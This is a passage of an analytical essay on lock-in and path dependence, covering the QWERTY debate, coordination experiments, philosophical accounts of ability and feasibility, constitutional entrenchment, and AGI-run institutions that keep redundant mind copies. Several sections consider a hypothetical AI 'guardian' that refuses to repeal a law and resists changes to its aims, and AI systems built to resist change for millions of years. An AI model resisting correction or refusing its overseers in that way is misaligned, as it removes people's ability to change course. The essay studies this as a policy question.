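- **A later government study.** In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful experiment for the General Services Administration. He found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's layout instead of on QWERTY, and concluded that a switch would never pay for itself. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that this study has faults too.
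- **Ergonomic research.** Later studies showed no clear advantage for Dvorak's layout. Puffert gives the range they cite as two to six percent at most.

The size of the new standard's advantage matters a lot in the 100-user example. If the new standard is only 5% better, a complete switch gains each user 5 units instead of 50. The trap still exists, because a user gains by moving only once 49 others have moved. But any switching cost above 5 units would leave users worse off even if everybody switched, and retraining a typist could easily cost more than that.

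The evidence is weaker against the other half of David's argument, that early accidents decided which layout became standard. As Puffert points out, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards won some well-known speed contests, but they did not address David's claim about typing instruction. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival layouts, without showing that any did so in the years that mattered. Manufacturers competed hard, so QWERTY may have spread because it was the best available design, but it may also have spread because it already had the most trained typists. An assessor can therefore doubt that QWERTY is a costly mistake while thinking that another layout could have become standard instead.

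### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path dependence into three degrees according to how much harm it does. They illustrated these with VHS and Beta, two incompatible formats for home video recorders:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects, but there is nothing to regret. This would be the case if the two formats were equally good and VHS won by chance.
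- **Second degree.** People later regret the choice, but could not have known better when they made it. This would be the case if Beta turned out to have advantages that nobody could have foreseen.
- **Third degree.** A better outcome was feasible, and people knew enough to choose it, but they failed to reach it. This would be the case if most buyers preferred Beta from the start but none knew that the others did too.

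A case is third-degree if there is, or once was, a feasible remedy that would have brought more than it cost, including the cost of arranging it. In the 100-user example with a switching cost of 20, a complete switch gains the users 3,000 units in total. If organising the switch would cost 3,500, there is no feasible remedy, and Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the old standard inefficient. If it would cost only 1,000, the case meets the test, because users are missing out on a net gain of 2,000 units.

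They think such cases are rare because a company could profit by helping users get the gain they are missing. Suppose a company owns the new standard and switching is free. It could pay early users just enough to make up the difference between the standards, starting at 100 units for the first user and falling to nothing once 40 have moved. These payments would total about 2,050 units. A later fee of 21 units per user would recover the money and leave everyone at least 29 units better off than before. With the switching cost of 20 units, the subsidies would total about 2,940 units, and the fee needed to recover them would take nearly all of the late movers' gain.

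Landowners can solve a similar problem by offering cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district and recovering the loss from later rents. The history of video recorders also suggests that a head start is not decisive. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for about two years. VHS machines, which used a larger cassette and could record for longer, arrived in 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months.

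### The laboratory test

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009) tested whether a worse option's head start could trap people in it. According to a summary from HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 people took part in groups of four.

Heggedal and Helland, who later repeated the experiment, describe its design in detail in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014). Each group had four players, two of each type, and the types were similar to buyers and sellers. Players earned more when they were on the same platform as the other type, and less when they shared it with the other player of their own type. For the first five periods only one platform was open, usually the worse one. For the next ten, players could choose either.

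In one version, each player earned 9 points per period after fees if all four were on the better platform, and 7 if all four were on the worse one. A player who left the worse platform while the other three stayed earned only 1. So either platform was stable once everyone was on it, as in the 100-user example.

Hossain and Morgan ran 60 of these contests. The market moved to a single platform every time, and never to the worse one. A better but more expensive newcomer took four periods to reach a 90% share, while a worse newcomer attracted some players for only two periods. A follow-up paper, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), also found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

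These results are strong evidence that small groups can escape a bad standard when leaving is easy. Leaving was easy here because players had no skills to relearn, and someone who tried the better platform too early lost six points for one period and could then go back. Finding three willing partners is also much easier than finding several million.

The results were also fragile. Heggedal and Helland recruited 108 students in Norway and first reproduced the original finding. They then increased only the reward for being on the worse platform with both members of the other type and no rival. Under standard theory, this should have no effect, because it doesn't make everyone sharing either platform a less stable outcome. But in the version described above, the better platform's share fell below 30%. Starting with the worse platform also made players about ten percentage points less likely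 to choose the better one.

These groups had failed to coordinate on any platform, so they weren't locked in either. In the final round, 27% of players were still changing platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original rewards. The closest laboratory evidence for a lasting trap comes from *Adoption of a New Payment Method* (Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang, 2017), where a better payment method competed with an established one. Either could win, depending partly on the fixed fee sellers had to pay to accept the new method.

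### What the defenders reply

In his 2000 essay, David objects that almost nothing can meet the definition of the third degree, because if everyone would gain from leaving, even after all the money and effort needed to arrange it, rational people would already have left. He uses "lock-in" for any stable situation that a system cannot leave without an outside shock, whether the situation is good, bad or no worse than the alternatives.

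On this usage, first- and second-degree features can be locked in too. They often last longer than third-degree features, because nobody can profit from ending them. Third-degree features should be the easiest to change, since an entrepreneur or a government can gain by organising the move. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that markets seldom leave easy gains unclaimed, many features could still be very hard to undo.

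David also argues that the damage from lock-in includes the cost of escaping it. Before 2000, organisations spent heavily on repairing software that might fail when the date changed. The repairs were worthwhile once the software was in use, but a different date format might have avoided much of the expense. People can use the test of feasible remedies to judge whether to pay to leave a bad situation now, but the test doesn't measure what they lost by getting into it.

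He also objects that a remedy does not have to come from a market. The economist Oliver Williamson distinguishes private remedies from public ones, and a government may be able to organise a switch that no company could. Puffert adds that the disputed cases usually involve imperfect foresight, so a technique becomes standard before anyone knows which is best.

### Features without an owner

Many features that matter for the long-run future have no owner who could subsidise the first people to switch and collect fees later. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) argues against the theory of lock-in for most economic examples, but makes an exception for an inefficient language because switching is so difficult. No company can own English, so none could pay people to learn a better language and recover the money by charging later generations to speak it.

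Social norms are similar. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that the first people to abandon a norm often end up worse off, even when everyone has reason to change. In the experiment in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, players who keep the current norm get 100 points, while someone who abandons it alone gets 20. The experimenters set the number of people needed to establish a new norm because real thresholds are difficult to predict. A reformer may therefore not know whether one more recruit will be enough or whether thousands more are needed. New laws can sometimes trigger the change, as can shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly made handshakes inappropriate.

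There is no market or outside government to organise a replacement for the world constitution. Only the world government has the authority to do so, and its members may owe their positions to the constitution. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves list people not yet born as one reason markets might fail. Most of the people affected by a constitution meant to last 10,000 years are not yet born, and they cannot pay anyone today to leave them a better one.

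### How obstacles combine

Some losses also weaken whoever would have to repair them. Suppose restoring the murky lake costs $6 million. When the lake was clear, visitors came to swim and fish, and the town could save $1 million a year, enough to pay for a restoration in six years. Now the visitors have gone and the town can save only $200,000 a year, so it would need 30 years. If phosphorus building up in the mud adds another $200,000 to the bill every year, the town will always be $6 million short. It could borrow the money and repay $1 million a year once the lake is clear, but only if a lender trusts the town to succeed.

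The town's position is worse if someone else benefits from the pollution. If the phosphorus comes from profitable farms upstream, their owners can spend some of the profits opposing any limit, while the town has less and less money to push for one. The town then faces an ecological threshold, a cost it cannot afford, and opponents who gain from the pollution.

Enforcement can also make coordination harder. In the example of 100 users without a switching cost, suppose a ruler who profits from the old standard can impose a 200-unit fine on up to ten of the people who have moved. The first ten to move are certain to pay. Once more than ten have moved, each of the *m* people who have done so expects to lose 2,000/*m* units, so the expected loss falls as more people move. The fines raise the tipping point from just over 40 people to 55. If supporters abroad promised to pay every fine, they would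 spend at most 2,000 units and bring the tipping point back to just over 40, but the first person to move would still get 1.5 units instead of 100.

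## Judging agents who could change it but will not

Sometimes the only obstacle to a change is that whoever could make it refuses. Suppose the world government entrusts one law to a guardian, an AI system that can repeal the law with a single command but that its makers designed to refuse. The guardian needs no money, allies or permission, so it seems to count among those who could repeal the law. Yet citizens who want the law gone may feel that petitioning the guardian is useless.

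Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid ability-based definitions in their Forethought study because of such cases. The problem also arises without a designer, as with the rulers in MacAskill's Forethought essay who could change society but never will.

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty for other reasons, some to understand what it is to have an ability and others to work out what we can fairly demand of people and governments. Their answers conflict, partly because they are answering different questions.

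### Trying, and being unable to try

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities, this theory holds that an agent is able to do something if and only if the agent would do it if it tried. This gives sensible answers in most cases. For example, it implies that a healthy adult can stand up but can't jump over a house. The guardian also counts as able, because the command would work if the guardian issued it.

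Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a man who is offered candy that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* gives a similar example in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish. Phelps could easily rescue someone drowning among harmless jellyfish if he tried, but the phobia prevents him from trying. The conditional analysis implies that the first man is able to take a red candy and that Phelps is able to rescue the drowning person, which many people find hard to believe.

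Attempts to repair the analysis tend to bring the problem back. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that favour the action, but the man with the aversion cannot form the desire. A more recent version requires only that some "practically available" action would lead to the result if the agent tried it. It does not explain why taking a red candy is practically available to most people but not to the man with the aversion. Vetter and Jaster (2017) find in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that dispositional theories share some of the same problems.

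A refusal can also come from what someone cares about most. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this volitional necessity, and his example was Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to, and he did not want to become someone who could. A phobia is different because the sufferer would usually be glad to lose it. The guardian is like Luther in this way if its design also leads it to resist any change to its aims.

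### Won't, can't and can't will

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) distinguishes between what people won't do, what they can't do, and what they can't bring themselves to do. On his account, people can do whatever they would tend to succeed at if they tried and did not give up. Joe, for example, is so uncaring that he will certainly never try to help his neighbour, but he can help her because he would tend to succeed if he tried. The mere possibility of success is not enough for ability, since anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck but nobody can do it on demand.

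Estlund asks whether being unable to will an action frees people from a moral duty to do it. He imagines Bill, who is too selfish to stop dumping his household rubbish by the roadside. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but it would be silly for him to claim that he therefore has no duty to stop. The excuse would be no better if everyone else on Earth made it too. A person too afraid of heights to cross a glass bridge and save several lives has a stronger excuse. Estlund thinks the fear may reduce the blame, but that the duty to cross remains.

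His conclusions about duty are little help to a forecaster. If all humans were too selfish to repeal an unjust law, it could be true both that they can and should repeal it and that it will last as long as humanity does.

Estlund sets aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, which may remove a duty. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, proposes a test for telling such cases from mere unwillingness. People are merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get them to act, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality. Someone who would kiss a frog for a large enough reward is able to kiss one, whereas someone close to death from exhaustion may be unable to stay awake for any reward.

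Stemplowska makes an exception for people who refuse because they think an action is wrong. Perhaps no incentive would make a decent person commit murder, but murder is still feasible for that person. In such cases, she asks whether an incentive would work if the person did not think the action wrong. She makes this exception because phobias limit what people can do, while moral beliefs express who they are.

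Her test is meant for people, and it gives odd results for machines. Suppose one guardian is designed to keep the law in force for as long as possible. It would repeal the law for a day if that were the only way to prevent a permanent repeal, so the test classifies it as unwilling rather than unable. Another guardian follows a fixed rule never to issue the repeal command, and no incentive would change its behaviour, so it counts as unable. Yet in ordinary circumstances the two guardians behave identically, and citizens may have no way to tell which one they have.

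Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, argues instead that the purpose of the concept of feasibility is to determine which actions are suitable objects of deliberation. He is almost certain never to read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a friend has told him that he would find them dull. Deliberating about whether to read them might be silly, or even irrational, but he could still settle the matter by deciding, so reading them is feasible. An action is infeasible if there is an insurmountable barrier to performing it, to deciding to perform it, or to having the decision determine whether it succeeds. Being unlikely to choose the action is not such a barrier.

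On this view, it matters why the guardian might repeal the law. Suppose it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so each century. If this is the chance that it will reconsider and decide on repeal, then repeal is one of its options. If it is the chance that a memory fault will send the command by accident, repeal would be a fluke, like hitting a bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded. Southwood does not count flukes as feasible, even though the law is equally likely to survive in both cases.

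### Whose unwillingness counts

Lawford-Smith argues in *Understanding Political Feasibility* that when we ask what is feasible for an agent, we should ignore that agent's own motivation but treat everyone else's as part of the circumstances. So it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea, because he only has to decide to, but much less feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on his decision.

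This rule belongs to a theory that she developed with Pablo Gilabert. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, describe a feasible state of affairs as, roughly, one that we could actually bring about. Their theory distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, from soft constraints, such as a hostile culture or an entrenched institution. Hard constraints rule an outcome out, while soft ones make it less likely. Lawford-Smith measures how feasible an outcome is with the formula

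SF(O) = P(O | max A)

where O is the outcome and max A is the available action that gives it the best chance. For the guardian, the best action is to issue the command, so the feasibility of repeal is close to 1. For citizens who have no influence over the guardian, the feasibility of repeal within a century is 1 in 10,000, whatever they do. If a well-argued petition would raise the guardian's chance of repealing the law to 1 in 1,000 per century, then repeal is ten times as feasible for them.

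This is common in politics. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, compares an American senator with volunteers who campaign for health-care reform. The senator can make a bill more likely to pass just by voting for it, while the volunteers need far more time and money to change the minds of voters and politicians. The senator might lose the next election by voting for the bill, but Silva counts this as a reason not to do it, not as a limit on what the senator can do.

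*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects to the rule because, if we assume that people try, we overlook cases in which something stops them from trying at all.

 Phelps's phobia is such a case, since assuming that he tries removes the only obstacle to the rescue.

### Three treatments of the guardian

An assessor can treat the guardian as an agent that could repeal the law, as part of the environment in which other people act, or as a random process with some probability of repealing the law. If its chance of repealing the law is 1 in 10,000 each century, regardless of what happened before, the law survives *n* centuries with probability 0.9999ⁿ. That is 99.0% for 10,000 years (100 centuries) and 36.8% for a million years (10,000 centuries).

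| Treatment | Question | Over 10,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the option | Can the guardian repeal the law? | Yes, so the law is reversible | Yes, so the law is reversible |
| Part of the environment | Can citizens without influence over the guardian get the law repealed? | No, so it is irreversible for them | No, although it will probably end anyway |
| Source of probabilities | Will the law survive? | Almost certainly, so it is locked in | Probably not, so it is not locked in |

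The law has a 63.2% chance of ending within a million years, which can make the coalition test misleading. If the test requires a strategy with at least a 50% chance of success and treats the guardian's behaviour as a fact about the environment, the citizens pass even if they do nothing in that time. The assessor should therefore also check how much their best strategy improves on doing nothing. If the test instead counts the guardian as one of "the others", the citizens fail, because their strategy has to work whatever the guardian does, including refusing forever.

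Citizens with some influence are in a better position than the table suggests. If they could keep the chance of repeal at 1 in 1,000 per century by petitioning continually, the law's chance of ending within 10,000 years would rise from about 1% to 9.5%. That is a large improvement for campaigners, but the law would still probably survive.

Each treatment suits a different user. The guardian's option matters to anyone who wants to reason with it or hold it responsible. A citizen planning a campaign should take its refusal as a given, and a forecaster needs the probabilities. Confusion arises when an answer meant for one user is given to another, as when officials reassure citizens that the law is reversible because the guardian could always repeal it.

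### Before and after the guardian exists

The makers' options depend on the date. Suppose they design the guardian in 2100, switch it on in 2110, and destroy the codes that can overrule it in 2120. Until 2110 they can cancel the project. For the next ten years they can use the codes to overrule the guardian. After that, they cannot repeal the law, although its wording has not changed.

A forecaster might date the lock-in earlier. If it becomes clear in 2105 that the makers will finish the project and destroy the codes, the law's long-run survival is already predictable. But the makers can still stop, so their opponents still have reason to keep trying in 2105.

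Lawford-Smith includes a time period in her definition of feasibility for this kind of reason. People who speak no Portuguese cannot speak it today, but they can learn it in a class and speak it later. The makers, by contrast, can repeal the law today but are about to lose that ability. They will still be responsible in 2121, when they are powerless to repeal it. Southwood gives the similar example of someone who borrows a friend's prized possession and deliberately burns it. There is no longer any point in deliberating about whether to return it, but the borrower is still at fault.

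The makers may promise to review the guardian carefully in 2119, before they destroy the codes. Whether this promise should reassure anyone depends on how we resolve a puzzle about Professor Procrastinate, which Estlund takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has a duty to accept and write a book review, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he should not accept, because we should judge his choice by what he will do later. Their opponents think he should accept, because he could write the review. Estlund takes no side, but insists that the professor has a duty to accept and write the review whichever side is right.

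If the makers would predictably skip their review, it is reckless to rely on that review when building the guardian, even though nothing would prevent them from carrying it out. The professor's case is harder to judge because the editor can find another reviewer. The makers cannot recover the codes, so they have more reason to take their own future negligence as given when they plan.

The law's makers might also keep the codes that let them change it. The Forethought study acknowledges that almost nobody may want to build an ultra-stable institution with a goal they could not change if they later changed their minds. If the makers kept the codes, only their own decisions could change the law, and an assessor would next have to judge how reluctant they were to change it.

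### Citizens designed to endorse their regime

MacAskill expects that the subjects of a dictator with advanced AI would probably endorse the regime, because someone would have designed them to. The dictator would not need to watch or control them, since nobody would ever rebel.

Suppose a regime has a million citizens and would fall if 100,000 of them stopped obeying it. On the conditional analysis, they can bring it down, because they would succeed if they all tried. But if each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being willing in a given year, about 100 will be willing that year. If their choices are independent, the chance that 100,000 will be willing in the same year is practically zero.

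Stemplowska doubts that assuming everyone tries is a good test of what a group can feasibly do. If everyone on Earth who could touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, they would almost certainly succeed, but it seems absurd to call this feasible when billions of them would not know that anyone wanted them to. She therefore adds the condition that members must be able to know how to carry out the joint action, or at least that it needs their contribution.

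This condition matters to the few citizens whose design has failed. Stemplowska discusses a case of Estlund's in which two doctors, Slice and Patch, go golfing while a patient dies. Surgery would save him only if Slice cuts and Patch stitches, and cutting without stitching would make his death more painful. She concludes that saving him is not feasible for them if neither can contact the other or has reason to expect the other to come. A citizen who secretly wants to rebel is in a similar position, since a lone revolt achieves nothing and the citizen may have no way to find the other 99 who are willing.

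Under her test for individuals, rebellion is infeasible for citizens if the designer gives them a terror of it that no incentive could overcome. It remains feasible if the designer instead makes them believe rebellion is wicked, as long as they would otherwise respond to incentives. The regime may be equally secure in both cases, so a designer could make it count as reversible just by instilling that belief instead of terror.

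### People who choose unshakeable beliefs

People may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to be certain of a faith whatever the evidence, and a political extremist who proves their loyalty by making a preference for their party irrevocable. Some preferences would be self-perpetuating, such as a wish to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey.

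Before the change, the zealot can still choose to stay open to evidence. Afterwards, the zealot could leave the faith in Estlund's sense if trying to leave would tend to succeed. But the zealot may be unable to decide to try, which is a barrier on Southwood's account. For other people, the zealot's belief is now part of the environment. This matters most for the long-run future if the zealot is a ruler who will live for thousands of years.

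The change was voluntary, but that may not make it more legitimate than designing obedient citizens. MacAskill points out that communities might strongly pressure their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of unpopular views. Someone who would lose their friends and job by refusing has little real choice. Even a free choice binds the person's later self, who has no say in it.

### A society that has already reflected

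A society that keeps its values because it has thought about them for a thousand years may be as predictable as the designed citizens, so the probability-based definition can count its values as locked in. Yet the society has every ability that the feasibility theorists discuss. Its members would succeed if they tried to change their values, they refuse out of conviction and not because of a phobia, and nothing prevents them from reopening the debate.

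There may be no date on which such a society stops being open, since its members may grow more confident gradually over hundreds of years of reflection. The Forethought study notes that this process could involve all of humanity or only a small group that holds power over everyone else.

The value of reflection depends partly on who takes part. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to defend their views against opponents. A dictator can avoid hearing any opposing arguments. A dictator's thousand years of solitary reflection is therefore weaker evidence of openness than a much shorter public debate, even if both end in equally firm convictions.

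### Whether the origin of the refusal matters

Suppose the members of two societies have the same convictions and are equally likely to abandon them on hearing a good argument. One society reached its convictions through centuries of debate, while a founder designed the other's members to have them. Should an assessor judge the two societies differently?

The best argument against doing so is that the future depends on what people are like now, however they came to be that way. Both societies have the same options and the same chance of changing, and a reformer would face the same task in each. It is also hard to say which origins would count as suspect. Children in the debating society took no part in the debates of earlier centuries and got most of their values from parents and teachers they did not choose.

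The best argument on the other side is that when a founder designs citizens to approve of a regime, their approval just repeats the founder's opinion. The approval of a million people would be some evidence that the regime is good if they had examined it and approved independently. Counting designed approval as a million endorsements would let any ruler manufacture as much support as they liked. It would also hide the founder's responsibility, since the citizens would seem to have chosen a regime that the founder chose for them.

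This second argument is convincing about legitimacy and blame, but it does not show that the designed society is more locked in. If historians discovered that the debating society's records were forged and that a founder had designed its members too, they would have good reason to think less of its consensus. But they would not need to revise a forecast that already took full account of how its members respond to arguments.

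Real assessors rarely know that much about how people would respond, so they can use the origins of people's views as evidence. A founder who designed citizens to protect a regime probably tried to make them resist good arguments as well as bad ones. People who have changed their minds several times in public debate have shown they can do it again. An assessor who learns that a founder designed a population's loyalty should therefore usually expect it to last longer, unless there is evidence that the founder left room for doubt or made mistakes.

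## Examining institutions and AI systems built to resist change

Entrenchment means deliberately making a rule or a hold on power harder to change than ordinary ones. Founders who want a rule to outlast them have seldom been able to design the people who would live under it, so they have relied on law. They usually require more than a simple majority for any amendment, and some constitutions also forbid certain amendments. Future founders may be able to leave enforcement to AI systems.

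### Article V of the United States Constitution

Article V uses both methods. Its official commentary, the Constitution Annotated's *Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022), describes two stages:

- **Proposal.** Two thirds of the members present in each house of Congress can propose an amendment. The legislatures of two thirds of the states (34 out of 50) can instead make Congress call a convention to propose one, but they have never done so.
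- **Ratification.** Three quarters of the states (38 out of 50) have to approve the proposal, either in their legislatures or in special conventions. Congress chooses which.

If every member is present, 34 senators or 146 representatives can stop Congress from proposing an amendment to the U.S. Constitution. Any 13 states can block ratification, and the 13 least populous states have less than 5% of the country's people. Congress has proposed 33 amendments, and the states have ratified 27. Members of Congress have introduced thousands of others that Congress never proposed, so Congress has been a much bigger obstacle than the states.

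The choice between legislatures and conventions can also matter because it changes who votes, even though the threshold stays at three quarters of the states. Congress has required conventions only once, for the 1933 amendment that repealed Prohibition, possibly in part because the temperance lobby was still powerful in the state legislatures.

The drafters of Article V had lived under a stricter amendment rule. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first charter, could change only if Congress and all 13 states agreed, so any state could veto a change. Charles Pinckney, a delegate from South Carolina, complained that important measures had failed even though 11 or 12 states supported them.

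### The clause that protects the Senate

Article V of the US Constitution originally protected two subjects from amendment. Until 1808, nobody could amend certain limits on Congress's power to restrict the slave trade and levy certain taxes. The second protection, which is still in force, prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming and California therefore each have two senators, although California has more than 60 times as many people.

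The clause goes back to Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who feared that three quarters of the states might act together against the rest. According to Linder's *What in the Constitution Cannot Be Amended?*, Sherman first asked the Constitutional Convention to require every state's approval for any amendment. When that failed, he eventually proposed dropping the amendment article, which would have made the whole Constitution unamendable. The delegates rejected this too but accepted the narrower protection for the Senate without debate.

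Some scholars have asked whether states could get around the Constitution's equal suffrage clause, which protects each state's equal vote in the Senate, in two steps. Suppose that 40 states want to distribute Senate seats by population. That is more than the 38 needed to ratify an ordinary amendment, but the clause forbids this one unless every state that would lose its equal vote consents. The 40 states could first pass an amendment that only deletes the clause. No state would lose its equal vote at this step, since each would still have two senators. They could then pass a second amendment to redistribute the seats, and nothing in the Constitution would forbid it.

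This argument has some support because the clause does not explicitly protect itself, and lawyers generally accept that the amending procedure can be used to amend itself. The Constitution Annotated replies that some states would still lose their equal vote without agreeing to it, which the clause forbids. The clause would also give small states little protection if the same 38 states that threatened them could delete it. Linder considers a similar manoeuvre against another unamendable provision, and thinks only "a hidebound formalist" would care whether it took one amendment or two.

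The reply is the more convincing account of what the drafters wanted, but no court has had to decide the question. The Supreme Court called the clause a "permanent and unalterable" exception in 1855, though only in passing. Any 38 states could end equal representation if judges accepted the two-step argument; otherwise, every state that stood to lose would have a veto. An assessor therefore has to predict how judges would interpret the clause before listing the coalitions that could make the change.

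### Germany's Article 79(3)

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, is easier to amend in most respects. An amendment needs two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. The states themselves do not have to ratify it. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

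The American clause lets a state agree to give up its equal vote, but Article 79(3) makes no exception for consent, so no German state or citizen can waive its protection of democracy. Most German constitutional lawyers also believe that parliament cannot delete Article 79(3) itself, which would rule out removing the article first and then abolishing what it protects.

The German clause protects broad principles, so more depends on how judges interpret it than if it protected something much easier to check, such as whether every American state still has two senators. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the authorities secretly monitor people's post and telephone calls without allowing those people to challenge this in court. Three judges dissented because they thought the amendment violated Article 79(3). The principles stayed in the text throughout, but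 the judges disagreed about what those principles ruled out.

### What an unamendable clause cannot stop

A precise clause may be easier to get around. Linder thinks an amendment abolishing the Senate should be valid, although it clearly conflicts with the words of Article V. He believes the drafters wanted to stop large states from weakening small ones, not to prevent every reform of the government's structure. Another scholar suggested that abolition would leave the states equal, since none would have any senators. An amendment could also keep the Senate but take away most of its powers. Small states might then still have equal votes in the Senate long after losing most of their influence.

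Unamendable clauses restrain judges and officials who accept the constitution's authority. Linder mentions an Arkansas case about an amendment that let justices of the peace try people for assault without an indictment. The state's constitution barred ordinary amendments from changing the right to an indictment, so the Arkansas Supreme Court refused to apply the amendment. It held that only a convention called to reform the government could make that change.

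Such clauses are much weaker against people who are ready to replace or ignore the constitution. In 1861, Congress tried to prevent civil war by proposing the Corwin Amendment, which would have banned any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. One senator asked, "Cannot the power that made unmake?" War broke out before enough states had ratified the proposal, and the country soon adopted an amendment abolishing slavery.

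Linder thinks the Corwin Amendment would probably not have saved slavery even if the states had ratified it. The Supreme Court might have interpreted it in a way that gave it no effect, a convention might have written a new constitution, or Congress and the states might have passed an amendment it forbade and left the courts to decide whether to enforce it. He also thinks people are most likely to propose unamendable provisions when a country is deeply divided, because they then expect their opponents to attempt an early repeal. An unamendable clause may therefore be a sign that the feature it protects is in danger.

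The American founders broke an entrenched rule. The Articles of Confederation required unanimity for any change, but the new Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it. Germany's Basic Law explicitly allows for its own replacement. Under Article 146, it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

### Storing a constitution in a mind

Legal entrenchment depends on each new generation of judges, soldiers and officials continuing to apply the old rules. In their Forethought study, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that would not need these people because AGI systems would do all the essential work. They assume that its founders can align these systems (make them competently pursue the intended goals), which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

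Finnveden and colleagues think the founders would need to solve only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. The AI systems could be only about as intelligent as humans. If the institution was already dominant, it could use slow and expensive safety methods without worrying that less careful competitors would overtake it. The systems would also not have to match their makers' judgment perfectly. A ban on weapons of mass destruction, for example, could work well even if the AI handled a few borderline cases differently than its makers would.

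The founders of an AGI-based institution would first have to record what they want. A written text is a poor record because it omits most of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing, for example. But the founders could store minds as well as words, perhaps as digital copies of their own brains or as AI systems that had spent a long time discussing unusual cases with them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the Constitution.

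This method would not require a single ruler or government to control the world. MacAskill suggests that two countries could create an AGI to enforce a treaty between them. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police AI systems would uphold the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally.

### The arithmetic of redundant copies

Damage to a computer can corrupt the data that make up a digital mind, so the institution would keep several copies and compare them regularly. If one copy differed from the rest, the institution would replace it with the majority version.

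Suppose that each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption every year, and that the institution repairs all the copies by majority vote at the end of the year. With three copies, the vote fails if at least two are corrupted in the same year. The probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies, at least three have to be corrupted at once, and with eleven, at least six.

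| Copies | Chance of failure per year | Over 1,000 years | Over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | Practically certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.00004% | 0.04% |

Each extra pair of copies, up to eleven, reduces the yearly risk by a factor of between 27 and 34, so a few extra copies are enough for extreme reliability as long as errors are independent. The figures slightly overstate the risk because they count every year with a corrupted majority as a failure. Randomly damaged copies would seldom match each other, so the institution might still be able to identify the intact ones.

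Regular repair matters as much as the number of copies. If the institution compared its eleven copies only once every ten years, each copy would have a 9.6% chance of being corrupted between checks. The vote would then fail about 0.023% of the time, and the institution would have an even chance of losing the original within about 30,000 years.

The calculation changes completely if one event can destroy all the copies. Suppose that such an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens at least once in a million years is

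1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A thousand copies would be no safer than eleven if a single event could destroy every copy. To bring the risk down to 1% over a million years, the institution would have to make that event a hundred times rarer. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest spreading copies across the Earth, and eventually through space, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

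### Fresh judges

Error correction keeps the stored minds the same, but the world around them changes. Suppose the world constitution gives every person one vote, and a thousand years later people can copy their own minds. The founders never considered whether a copy should also have a vote.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask it to judge the case. The copy would have to learn only what it needed for the case, and it would not have spent a thousand years being influenced by colleagues, lobbyists or its own earlier decisions.

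What the judge learns first can still affect its verdict. It might give copies the vote if the briefing begins with a copied woman who remembers her whole life and fears losing her rights, but refuse if it begins with a candidate who made a million copies of himself on the eve of an election. The institution could start up many judges, give them the same facts in different orders, and let them discuss their disagreements. The judges could also advise on how to brief the next group.

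There are three signs that a judge's values may have drifted:

- Its verdict plainly contradicts the original values, in a way that any sensible person would recognise.
- A less informed copy, on hearing a short and accurate summary of its reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule the original never wanted broken.
- Its verdict depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

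The less informed copy is a useful check, but it may be wrong. Someone who has never studied medicine might be horrified by an accurate summary of heart surgery. An institution that always trusted its least informed judges would avoid some kinds of drift, but it would also reject many good discoveries.

### Supervision, resetting and refusal

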